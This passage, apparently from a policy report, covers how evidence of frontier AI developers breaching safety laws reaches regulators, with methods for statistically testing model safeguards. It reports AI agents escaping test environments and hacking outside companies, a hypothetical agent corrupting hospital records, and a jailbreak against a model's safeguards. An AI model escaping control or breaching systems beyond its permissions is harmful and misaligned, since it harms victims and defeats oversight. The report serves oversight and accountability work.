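| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | Substitute tests and outside evaluators' results | Raw results and the internal experts' reasoning |
| What did OpenAI think the clause meant? | The text, and a note that OpenAI had "recently realized" it was ambiguous | Drafts of the clause and messages showing when staff noticed the problem |

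The Safety Advisory Group's decision is probably the most important of these records. OpenAI promises in the framework to document the reports the group receives, its decisions and its reasoning. OpenAI's explanation is more credible if the group concluded before deployment that the clause did not apply, but it looks like an excuse if the first mention of ambiguity came after staff noticed that the safeguards were missing.

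Good faith may give OpenAI only limited protection, because SB 53's good-faith exception applies to the ban on misleading statements and not to the duty to comply with the framework. An attorney general could still seek a small penalty, or none, for an honest misreading.

Nolan reports that the attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher, writing after 20 March, mentions no decision. Outsiders cannot infer from this that the office rejected the allegation, since it would have given the same answer during an active investigation.

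The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had written a fairly specific framework and disclosed the weakness of its monitoring. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI broke the law, acknowledges that enforcement in this case would punish the company for making good commitments and being honest about them. Other developers may respond by publishing less, which would make it harder for outsiders to find gaps between what companies commit to and what they do.

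Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, used the same method after the Hugging Face hack in July. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), he compared the models' conduct with the framework's description of "Critical" cyber capability and said he thought the internally deployed model appeared to meet it. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of such models until it has specified adequate safeguards. Attorneys general were also following the public record. Their joint letter to OpenAI in August, Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), links to press reports about the hack.

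### Test results as evidence

Outsiders can also produce evidence by testing a model themselves. A complaint does not have to satisfy the rules of evidence, but evidence offered in a lawsuit does, and a state's lawyers will not rely on a result they cannot defend. Federal courts require a party to offer enough proof to support a finding that a record is what the party claims, and to show that an expert's method is more likely than not reliable. California's courts have comparable rules.

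A screenshot of an alarming answer is weak evidence because it omits most of what produced the answer. Researchers should save the complete prompts, including any instructions placed before the conversation, along with the settings, the tools available to the model, every output, the exact model version and the date. Developers frequently change and withdraw hosted models, so without the version and date a company can say that the failure came from a different model or that nobody can reproduce it. OpenAI faced this problem in its own tests of GPT-5.3-Codex. Its outside testers had worked with earlier models, and OpenAI cautioned that some results might differ with the newer one.

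A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a researcher should run a test repeatedly and report the number of attempts along with the number of failures. The way attempts are counted can greatly change the result. In one of OpenAI's cyber tests, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would pass such a scenario about 56% of the time (1 − 0.95^16).

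The UK AI Security Institute's test of the same model's safeguards is an even clearer case. Its staff wrote a universal jailbreak, a prompt meant to defeat the safeguards on many different requests, which scored 0.778 with up to 200 attempts. If every request were equally vulnerable, a success rate of only about 0.75% per attempt would produce that score. A complaint that the jailbreak "works 78% of the time" would be badly wrong, although the difference may not matter to someone whose program retries automatically.

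The researcher must also be able to show that nobody altered the files. As soon as the test ends, the researcher usually computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, then stores the originals and logs everyone who handles them. Federal courts can accept a qualified person's written certification based on the hash instead of live testimony about the copying. Someone still has to explain in court how the test worked and what counted as a failure, so the person who designed it should be willing to testify.

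### A worked example

Suppose a developer says that its model refuses to help people break into industrial control systems. A researcher sends it 200 independently written requests for such help, having decided beforehand what counts as a failure, and it complies with 12. The observed failure rate, p, is 12/200, or 6%. A common way to calculate a 95% confidence interval, the Wilson method, uses the formula

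(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where n is 200 and z is 1.96. This gives a range from about 3.5 to 10.2%.

Whether the result contradicts the developer depends on what the developer promised. If it said that the model never provides such help, one authentic failure is enough. If it claimed a failure rate below 1% on requests like these, 12 failures in 200 requests are strong evidence against the claim, because a model with a true rate of 1% would fail that often or more in only about one in a million such tests. If it claimed a rate below 5%, the result does not refute the claim, because a model with a true rate of 5% would fail at least 12 times in about 30% of such tests.

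The calculation also assumes the runs are independent. If the researcher used 20 requests ten times each, and all 12 failures came from two of them, the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 200. The sensible conclusion would be that 2 of 20 requests caused failures, with an interval from about 3 to 30%. A researcher who ran many tests and reported only the worst results should disclose the others, because the developer's lawyers will ask about them.

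Even a flawless test does not show how often ordinary users receive dangerous answers, since the researcher chose the requests. It also does not show that anyone could have caused harm with the answers, or that the developer knew of the problem. It proves a violation of SB 53 only if the developer promised in its framework a level of protection that the test shows to be missing. Whoever files the complaint should therefore ask the attorney general to obtain the developer's own results for the same safeguard, which would show what the developer knew when it released the model.

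### The researcher's own legal risk

Testing a model for dangerous behaviour often means breaking the developer's terms of service, which commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards. The company can close the account, which ends the test, or sue for breach of contract. Computer-misuse law is a more serious but less likely threat. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that, under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a person who is entitled to obtain information does not exceed authorised access merely by using it for an improper purpose. A researcher who sends hostile prompts through their own account therefore has a good defence, but one who borrows another person's login or uses the model to get into the company's servers has a much weaker one.

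Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not bind companies or state prosecutors, and it may not cover tests for harmful advice rather than security flaws. California's own computer-misuse statute allows the owner of a system to sue.

Watchdog groups face legal costs even if they never test a model. In 2025, in connection with its litigation against Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project and Encode for documents about their funding and their work on OpenAI's restructuring. California law strongly protects people from defamation claims when they write to an agency to prompt official action. It gives less protection to a press release that repeats the accusation, so a group has reason to word its public statements more cautiously than its complaint.

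### Safe harbours and flaw disclosure

A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects researchers from legal action if they follow certain rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers, as ways to learn more than developers choose to disclose. The state legislature adopted only part of this advice in SB 53, which gives whistleblower protection to some employees but no safe harbour to outside testers.

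Shayne Longpre and colleagues made a more detailed proposal in March 2025, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted researchers to report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would promise not to pursue researchers who follow those rules, and would run disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs. A coordinating body would pass reports to other companies, because a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, published a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their own systems as authorised, but they cannot authorise testing of anyone else's.

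In coordinated disclosure, researchers normally tell the developer about a flaw first and delay publication until the developer has had time to fix it. The fix protects users but may also remove evidence needed for enforcement. A researcher who suspects a violation should finish the repeat runs and secure the files before contacting the company. They should also read a disclosure programme's confidentiality terms before joining, since these may restrict what they can later tell the public.

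### Public incident reports in California

Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services through the same mechanism that developers use. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a report must include the date of the incident, a short and plain statement of what happened, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

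Few outsiders will be able to explain why an event qualifies as a reportable incident under SB 53, because most of the categories require serious harm and outsiders will rarely see a model deceive its developer. A researcher who finds deception in a test designed to provoke it has probably not found a reportable incident, because the law excludes such tests. The Midas Project's allegation would not have qualified either, because a missing safeguard is not an incident.

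From 2027, the office must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the incidents it has reviewed. It does not have to review reports from the public, so a report that nobody opened may not be included. The office may pass reports to other authorities, but someone who suspects a violation should also write directly to the attorney general.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

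Anyone can report a company to the FTC through its website. The agency adds reports to a database that law enforcement agencies across the country can search, but it does not resolve individual reports. Campaign groups usually send a longer letter asking for an investigation, with the evidence and legal argument attached.

The letter has to describe a practice that is deceptive or unfair under the agency's legal tests. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A complaint about an advertisement that calls a chatbot safe for children fits the deception test well. The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation fits it poorly, because few customers choose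 a coding tool based on how its maker monitors the model internally.

Test results can be decisive when a company has advertised a specific figure. In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The agency alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and Workado accepted an order barring it from making such claims without reliable evidence.

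It is harder to tell whether a campaign group's letter has any effect. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI over GPT-4. In July the press reported that the agency was investigating the company. The FTC may have been responding to the letter or to the many other public concerns about ChatGPT that spring.

### Petitions over OpenAI's restructuring

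State attorneys general also supervise charities, and OpenAI began as one. Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI operates, and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, therefore had authority over its restructuring. Members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's purpose unless an attorney general lets them sue as relators, so campaign groups petitioned the two officials instead.

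In May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general's offices and with nonprofit groups, OpenAI dropped its plan to shift control from its nonprofit to its for-profit arm, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. It then proposed to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated mission as well as its shareholders' interests. In *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer group Public Citizen urged the attorneys general to reject a plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the business, and argued that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

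On 5 September Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI themselves. They cited deaths linked to chatbots, and said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this. On 28 October both allowed the restructuring to go ahead after OpenAI made a series of commitments:

- The nonprofit appoints the new corporation's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
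- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit, and can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board.

The petitions may not have produced these commitments, even though they came first. Both offices had been reviewing the plans for months, and the deaths gave them a separate reason to insist on safety terms. Public Citizen also did not get what it asked for, since the attorneys general let the restructuring proceed. The petitioners more likely influenced OpenAI's retreat in May, because nonprofit groups took part in the discussions that preceded it, but outsiders cannot separate the petitioners' influence from that of the officials who could block the deal.

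Both attorneys general had unusual leverage before October because OpenAI wanted their clearance. Petitioners now have to persuade them to reopen a finished agreement. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to do so. It argued that evidence from the trial between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shows that the company abandoned its charitable mission (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The trial gave outsiders access to internal evidence that they could not have compelled OpenAI to provide.

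The October commitments also impose new duties on OpenAI that outsiders can check its conduct against. A group that suspects the Safety and Security Committee of approving a model without a proper review could ask Bonta to obtain the committee's minutes, even if OpenAI had fully followed its published framework.

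## Evidence that companies hold about themselves and each other

Outside researchers work mostly from what a developer publishes. The records of what a model did belong to the developer that ran it, a business that it harmed, the partners that tested or hosted it, and occasionally a competitor. Frontier AI laws require only the developer to report incidents, and only the types of incident that the laws list.

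### What a developer must report about itself

The developer usually has the best evidence, including the model's full activity logs and the messages in which staff discussed them. It also has the most to lose by sharing this evidence, because a report can lead to an investigation, lawsuits from victims and lost customers.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require developers to report safety incidents, but their deadlines run from different moments. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident and does not define discovery. The New York text, published by the New York State Senate, gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore cannot postpone New York's deadline by leaving an internal inquiry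 open, but in California it could argue that it discovered nothing until the inquiry ended.

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no exact deadlines. Those come from the EU's Code of Practice, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

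| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Four kinds of critical safety incident, most of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm | The same four | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights duties; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach |
| **Clock starts** | Discovery of the incident | Determination or reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Awareness of the model's involvement |
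| **Deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Later reports** | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that |
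| **Confidentiality** | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt, even after the office passes the report to another public body | The Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and other sensitive information |

Both states also require a developer to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if it finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

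The reports also differ in content. An American report has to include only the same few basic facts that members of the public must give. A final report under the Code must also trace the chain of events, identify the victims and analyse the root cause, including the inputs the model received and the safeguards that failed. That material could give an investigator much of a case. With an American report, the investigator would have to demand it separately.

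The European Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not consider filing a report an admission of wrongdoing, but it is unclear whether this will hold in practice. Even if it does, the facts in a report can still lead investigators to a violation.

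### One incident under three laws

Suppose a large frontier developer sells a model in California, New York and the EU. On Monday 1 March 2027, an agent running on that model escapes from an internal test, breaks into a hospital's network in Ireland and corrupts its appointment records. On 3 March an engineer notices unexplained outgoing traffic. At noon on 10 March the developer matches the traffic to the hospital's public account of the attack and concludes that its agent was responsible. At noon on 12 March the hospital tells the developer that a patient was injured because staff could not find her records.

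The European reporting period starts no later than 10 March, when the developer learns of its model's role. The developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so its first report is due on 15 March, or on 12 March if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. These deadlines could be earlier if the engineer's records from 3 March show that the company already had good reason to suspect its agent.

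In California and New York, the developer does not have to report losing control of the model until that causes death or bodily injury. The developer learns of the injury on 12 March, so it must report by noon on 15 March in New York and by 27 March in California. New York's law applies because the model operates in the state, even though the victim is in Ireland.

The developer would have different deadlines if nobody had been hurt or if it had never released the model:

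| Version of the incident | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, patient injured | 27 March | Noon on 15 March | 15 March |
| Released model, nobody injured | Probably no report | Probably no report | 15 March |
| Model used only for research, patient injured | 27 March | Noon on 15 March | Possibly no report |

The states' entry in the second row is only "probably" because the agent might have deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception is reportable even if no one is injured.

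The European answer in the third row depends on an exclusion. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act does not regulate models used for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market. However, the European Commission's *Recital 115* refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use", and signatories of the Code promise to report incidents throughout a model's life. A recital can help a court interpret the Act but cannot create a duty by itself, so the exclusion probably protects a developer whose research model never reaches the market. It is less likely to protect the developer if the agent ran on a new version of a model already on sale.

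The American 24-hour rule applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, but loss of control usually counts as one only after someone is hurt. Read literally, the rule does not require the developer to warn anyone while its agent is out of control in the hospital's network but has not yet injured a patient.

### How the Hugging Face hack became public

Hugging Face announced the July 2026 hack before anyone outside OpenAI could have known who was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and hired forensic specialists. It advised users to replace their access tokens, the digital keys to their accounts. It attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but could not say whose. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July,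 still did not name OpenAI.

OpenAI later said that the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and that on 20 July, a week after it ended, the company concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. It announced this the next day. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports OpenAI's statement that its security team had discovered the models' anomalous activity. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test.

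More details came out in stages. Hugging Face released a technical timeline on 27 July. Fortune (2026) describes a 23-page Hugging Face report, to which OpenAI contributed, and a seven-point update that OpenAI added to its own announcement. In that update, dated 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said outside advisers were helping it check what the models had done inside both companies' networks and how the models had affected others. Lau and colleagues note that Reuters later reported that the agent had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology firm.

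On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and two outside organisations published their own findings the same day. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. An investigator can use that admission to ask when each signal appeared and who saw it.

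OpenAI probably did not have to report the hack under SB 53, because nobody was injured. The RAISE Act was not yet in force. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the hack in Europe. If the Code applied, OpenAI had five days from 20 July to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI first said that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. It later attributed the activity behind the incident to a research model that it did not intend to release, which would strengthen an argument that the AI Act's research exclusion applied. Because such reports are confidential, outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

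The Australian government took much longer to learn of an intrusion into a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The intrusion happened in June 2026, and the government heard of it on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. The delay alone does not prove that anyone missed a reporting deadline, because the American and European deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident or its model's role in one, which may be long after the intrusion. Even a prompt report to California might not have helped Australia, because SB 53 lets the state pass incident reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the US federal government, but does not mention foreign governments.

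OpenAI adopted a disclosure framework in September 2026. A voluntary framework like this can cover incidents that the statutes omit, but a company can usually change it at any time. SB 53 would make the commitments binding if OpenAI included them in its statutory safety framework, which must already describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

### Companies harmed by a model

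A company that a model attacks can see from its own systems when the intruder arrived, which accounts it used and what it took, but it usually cannot see who was running the model or why the safeguards failed. Hugging Face could prove on 16 July that something had broken in, but only OpenAI's records could show that OpenAI had switched safeguards off. An authority therefore needs evidence from both companies, and it can also use the victim's logs to find gaps in the developer's account.

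Older laws sometimes require victims to report incidents. California businesses must notify residents whose personal data an intruder has obtained, and must send the attorney general a sample of the notice if it goes to more than 500 people. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Neither rule requires the victim to find out whether an AI model was responsible, or to explain what the model's developer did wrong.

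A victim may want to report an attack to get police help in stopping it or to recover its losses. But reporting can expose the victim's poor security and bring lawsuits from customers whose data it lost. A victim that depends on the developer's business may prefer a private settlement. Such an agreement cannot normally prevent the victim from answering a subpoena, an official demand for evidence, but it can discourage the victim from volunteering anything.

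When a victim and a developer cooperate, the public account of an incident can improve, as it probably did when OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report. But they may also resolve disagreements about what happened before an authority sees the evidence, so investigators should ask for the victim's original logs and early notes as well as the agreed report. When California sued OpenAI in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office was still asking anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times.

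### Business partners and customers

Business partners can see parts of a developer's operations that victims cannot. A testing company knows how it set up an evaluation and what the developer asked it to test. A cloud provider may have records of network traffic, and a large customer knows what the model did in its own product. A customer's complaints to the developer can be especially valuable because they show when the developer learned of a failure.

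Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July 2026 shows why a developer's testing partner might hesitate to report a safety failure. According to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic said its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests after a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. A partner in that position would have important evidence about the mistake but might share the blame for it. It could report early to get its own version on record, or say nothing and hope the developer took the blame.

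Contracts are another obstacle. Testing and supply agreements usually require confidentiality, and SB 53's ban on contracts that block disclosure protects only covered employees. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets to officials covers individuals, not companies. But most confidentiality agreements allow disclosures that the law compels. A partner willing to help can ask its lawyer to tell an attorney general's office that it holds relevant records, without revealing their contents. The office can then subpoena the records, which gives the partner a much stronger defence if the developer sues.

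A partner may also stay silent because it needs access to the developer's models. Losing that access might cost it more than a lawsuit for breach of contract. American frontier AI laws do not protect businesses from this kind of retaliation.

The European Code makes reporting somewhat easier. A signatory must tell users, downstream providers (companies that build AI systems on its models) and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents to it or to the authorities. Downstream providers also have a formal right to complain to the AI Office. The Code does not release any of these parties from confidentiality agreements.

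### Rival developers

A rival rarely has access to another developer's internal information, but it understands the technology better than most investigators do. Engineers who monitor their own company's AI agents would know which logs OpenAI should have kept, how quickly someone should have noticed the escape and whether OpenAI's explanation is technically plausible. Even without confidential information, they could help an attorney general write a precise request for documents.

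Rivals can also test each other's products. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were considerably more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. Both companies had agreed to these tests, but a secret test could lead to a lawsuit, because developers' terms of service often ban competitors from using their models to build rival products and may also ban attempts to bypass safeguards.

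A developer that reports a rival's safety failure gains if an investigation delays the rival's release, so it may exaggerate a minor failure or leave out facts that help the rival. Investigators therefore have reason to check its evidence, but logs supplied by a competitor can still be genuine. The developer also takes a risk, because investigators may ask whether it tests its own models in the same way.

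American competition law is less of an obstacle to reporting a rival than companies may fear. Courts generally protect genuine attempts to persuade the government to act, even if a competitor suffers as a result. The legal risk is greater if rivals collect the evidence together, because they might exchange prices or release plans, or agree to delay products. A developer can reduce this risk by going to the authority alone and keeping commercial information out of its submission. It also needs to know where its evidence came from, since a newly hired engineer may have brought a former employer's trade secrets.

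Developers have given authorities information about each other, but no publicly known case involves evidence that a rival broke a safety duty. Meta wrote to California Attorney General Rob Bonta in December 2024 to oppose OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. In February 2026 OpenAI told a US congressional committee that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using the outputs of American models to train its own. Anthropic made similar allegations that month against three Chinese companies and said it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities. Anthropic's complaint was mainly about copying, but it is the closest of these cases to a safety complaint because the company also argued that the copied models might lack safeguards.

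The European Code gives the AI Office a way to draw on a company's expertise about a rival's failure without the company having to accuse the rival. A signatory must update its safety report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting a model's risks has been seriously weakened. A serious incident or near miss involving another company's similar model can provide those grounds. After the Hugging Face hack, for example, Google might have had to explain whether its own agents could escape in the same way, and its answer could help the AI Office judge what OpenAI should have foreseen.

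### Whether enforcement discourages disclosure

OpenAI's disclosure quickly created legal problems for the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. California sued in November. Other developers could conclude that they should investigate less thoroughly, write less down and disclose only what a victim is likely to reveal anyway.

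A developer can expect to save money by hiding an incident unless the penalty for hiding it is large enough. Let L be what disclosure costs the developer in fines, damages and lost business, p the chance that a hidden incident becomes public anyway, and F the extra penalty for hiding it. Hiding the incident costs p(L + F) on average, so disclosure is cheaper only if F is greater than L(1 − p)/p. If L is $50 million and p is 20%, F must exceed $200 million, which is 200 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one failure to report. If p is 90%, F must exceed about $5.6 million.

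The Hugging Face case resembles the second example. The victim had already published an account and contacted law enforcement, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret for long. Its disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if only its own staff knew of an incident. OpenAI published a much more detailed report in August, after the legal threats had begun, but by November Bonta's office was complaining that the company had not answered "detailed questions". Refusing to answer may be an effect of enforcement or an ordinary precaution before a lawsuit.

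One answer to the problem is to make reporting mandatory and punish concealment severely. Uber hid a 2016 data breach affecting 57 million people and paid the hackers $100,000. After new management disclosed the breach, the company paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and a jury later convicted its former security chief over the cover-up. Mandatory disclosure may also reduce harm. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that US state notification laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average, but it did not measure how many companies complied. There is even less evidence on AI, as California does not have to publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027.

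An authority can also reduce penalties for companies that report promptly. If it halved L for these companies in the first example, the extra penalty needed to make disclosure worthwhile would fall from $200 million to $75 million. SB 53 bases the penalty on the severity of the violation and does not guarantee a reduction for reporting, although the attorney general can choose to seek a smaller penalty. The attorney general cannot limit what victims claim in their own lawsuits, and those claims may be the larger part of L.

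The US Environmental Protection Agency offers such discounts on penalties to companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if the agency had offered them immunity for what they disclosed. This contradicts the simple claim that enforcement silences companies, and suggests that leniency works better when companies also fear an inspection. But environmental inspectors can visit a factory and measure its pollution, while no American state agency routinely inspects AI developers' internal tests.

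Aviation uses confidentiality as well as leniency. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, does not use these reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. It also usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports, which strongly suggests that people trust the system. It is harder to show how many accidents it has prevented, because aircraft, training and regulation improved over the same period.

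NASA's scheme would be difficult to copy for frontier AI. Only a few companies train such models, so removing a company's name from a report might not hide its identity. The scheme also mainly protects individuals, while the evidence about an AI incident usually belongs to the developer. The FAA has a separate programme that lets airlines avoid fines if they disclose violations and correct them immediately. This programme has failed at least once. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory crack inspections on 46 aircraft, but it kept flying them for several days with an FAA supervisor's knowledge. Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

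Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced on the day OpenAI admitted its role in the hack, would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. The system would be most useful for near misses, such as an agent that escapes a test but is caught before it reaches another company, because state laws rarely require developers to report these and there is no victim to report them.

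## What auditors and evaluators may tell the authorities

An independent auditor checks whether a developer has complied with a stated standard, such as its own safety framework. An evaluator tests models or studies their behaviour and need not give an opinion on compliance. If a developer lets either into its offices, they may see internal records that a researcher with a customer account could not obtain, and may find unreported near misses in the logs.

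The developer usually chooses its auditors and evaluators, pays them or controls their access, and has them sign a confidentiality agreement. An auditor can therefore have evidence that an attorney general needs but no right to hand it over.

### Four rules for reporting a finding

An auditor may find that a developer released a model without a safeguard test that the developer's framework requires. If the auditor reports only to the developer, the developer can run the test late or ignore the finding. The attorney general won't learn of it unless someone leaks the report or investigators are already far enough along to demand it.

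If the developer must publish a summary of the audit, everyone learns that the audit took place and roughly what it concluded. But the developer writes the summary, and "one deviation from release procedures" could mean either a missing signature or a missing test. If the state can request the report, an official can read the finding itself, provided someone thinks to ask. An authority that isn't looking for the missing test will learn about it only if there is a duty to alert the state directly.

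### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year from 2028 to audit their compliance. The state has access to the audit report, and the public gets a summary. The developer picks the auditor and may pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. An auditor who wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to please the developer. The audit provisions do not require the state to approve the auditor or limit how long a developer may keep the same one.

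The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality. The auditor must write a report on whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

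This report goes to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state emergency management agency. Both can also ask for access to the report, but the developer can again redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. A developer could redact the most useful part of the report, such as the account of its missing safeguard test, by arguing that it would show attackers where the model is weak.

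The audit provisions do not require auditors to alert the state, and do not expressly permit them to when a confidentiality clause forbids it. An individual auditor could rely on the federal trade secret immunity, but that immunity does not mention breach of contract. A court might refuse to enforce a clause that conceals lawbreaking, but few auditors will want to risk a lawsuit that tests this.

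The attorney general can still use a redacted report, because investigators who see a blacked-out paragraph under the heading "material deviations" will know what to subpoena. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. The legislators seem to have expected such subpoenas, because they exempted unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests in case the state obtained either.

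The audit covers only the Act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor would examine a developer's handling of incidents only because the framework must describe it, and would not have to say whether the developer had missed the 72-hour reporting deadline.

Annual audits are also slow to reveal violations. If an auditor finishes on 31 March 2028 and the developer skips a required test the next day, the following year's audit might not record the omission until March 2029. If the redacted copy is sent 30 days later, the state could learn of the violation almost 13 months after it happened.

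### Voluntary verification in California

California dropped compulsory audits from SB 53 and a year later adopted a voluntary scheme, SB 813. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes a framework under the state's Government Operations Agency for "independent verification organisations", which will assess AI systems and models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

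Because the framework is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part. An attorney general cannot infer much from its absence, since a developer with nothing to hide might also stay out to avoid the cost. Even where these organisations may share information with the state, they can do so only about companies that came to them.

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The registry mainly helps the state supervise auditors rather than developers. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, an automated summary of the bill as it stood in March 2026, lists bans on conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure, and a role for the agency in managing reports of misconduct. The disclosure ban protects clients, but without an exception for reports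 to an enforcement authority, it would further discourage auditors from reporting violations they find.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models through internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside "auditor or evaluator", and appoint an independent committee of its board to receive their reports.

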